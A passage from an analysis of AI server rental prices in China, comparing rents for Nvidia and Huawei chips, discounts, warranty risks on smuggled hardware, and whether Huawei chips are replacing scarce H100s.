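| Huawei 910C | 158 | 1,264 | 66,000 yuan | on offer |

The two largest Nvidia lots in the table had 1,024 chips each, about a tenth of what laboratories already needed in 2024 to train a very large model. Ten such lots in ten buildings would be hard to use together to train one model. The rent of four servers therefore shows what a start-up pays, but is little guide to what a laboratory would have to pay to assemble a cluster, or whether it could.

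SMM found that in September neither order size nor contract length earned much of a discount, although large customers normally pay less per server. A five-year offer for 128 H100 servers, which SMM reported in October, was only 3% below the one-year quote for the same chip in another region. The provider had raised its price because more customers were interested and the data centre was charging it more.

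Short-term customers had the hardest time. The bidder who found no H100 servers in early September had offered 100,000 yuan a month, 18% above the top of SMM's index. Owners have good reason to refuse short rentals. Three months at 100,000 yuan bring in 48,000 yuan more than three months at the five-year rate of 84,000, but the owner loses 84,000 if the server then stands empty for a month. A customer renting for three months would probably have had to bid well above 100,000. SMM concluded that deals depended on availability rather than price.

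Some quoted rents are for servers that are already leased and so unavailable to a new customer. In August, SMM reported that six B200 servers were for sale with a tenant paying 100,000 yuan a month for each. That week, SMM put the rent of an H200 server, which is slower, at 140,000 yuan a month. The B200 tenant had presumably signed before prices rose.

Buyers of smuggled chips also risk having to pay for repairs, because Nvidia does not service them. At 22 million yuan a server, one failed B300 costs about 2.75 million yuan to replace. H20 buyers can get a warranty, because the chip entered China lawfully. SMM reported one branded 141 GB H20 server with a three-year warranty at 3.25 million yuan, compared with 2.4 million for a new 96 GB server in the same region. It attributed the difference partly to the brand and the warranty. But the 141 GB version rents for 37% more than the 96 GB version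 and this server cost 35% more, so memory alone could explain the whole difference. One server is too few to show what a warranty is worth.

### Old chips at work, and the move to Huawei

According to SMM, companies that serve finished models to users want to rent a few servers immediately and will pay extra for them, while companies that train models want many servers for a long time. Both compete for the same limited stock of H100s and H200s. The H200 is the most traded chip for training models of around 300 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the trillion-parameter models that Chinese laboratories now release. On this evidence, Chinese companies are using the older chips on the market mostly for fine-tuning, mid-sized training and running finished models.

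Gaming cards serve the lower end of the market. In July, one consumer platform was renting RTX 4090 servers for 6,800 yuan a month, up from 5,800 the previous October, and could find none below 6,000. Large clusters of 4090s were out of stock, so the shortage had reached even cards with 24 GB of memory.

Some of the work of running models is moving to Huawei's newest chips. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that software changes by DeepSeek made the chip generate text 2.75 times as fast, reaching about 30% of a GB200's speed. The Huawei chip has 17% of the GB200's peak 8-bit rate but half its memory speed, which again shows how much text generation depends on memory. It is still about three times slower than the GB200 at reading prompts, and further behind at training new models. DeepSeek has exceptional engineers, so a smaller company would probably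 get much less out of the same hardware.

ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* judges the older 910C slightly worse than the H20 for training, although the 910C's peak rate is five times as high. Software and the links between chips could explain some of that gap, but the article also overstates the B200's rate by about a factor of two, so its comparisons should be treated with caution. Renters value the 910C more highly. It rents for 66,000 yuan, which is almost as much as an H800 and about a quarter more per H100-equivalent. Beijing's pressure to buy domestic chips may also support that rent, even without a shortage of Nvidia chips.

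The 910B is a better test, because SMM quoted it both before and after H100 bids rose over the summer. In July, SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026) gave rents of 13,500 to 15,000 yuan a month from two operators. The online price in September was still about 15,000, although budgets for short-term H100 servers had risen 27% over the same weeks. Several small lots were on offer at 20,000 in September, but customers could move those machines to another site, which is a valuable option, and July's public list price had been about 22,000 before the discount for an annual lease. If renters who could not find H100s had turned to the 910B in large numbers, its online price should have risen as well.

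Huawei could not have supplied many more 910Cs in any case. ChinaTalk expects it to make 300,000 to 600,000 in 2026, and much of that production depends on processors that TSMC made before controls tightened. One estimate, in the list of studies that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI chips*, is that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre.
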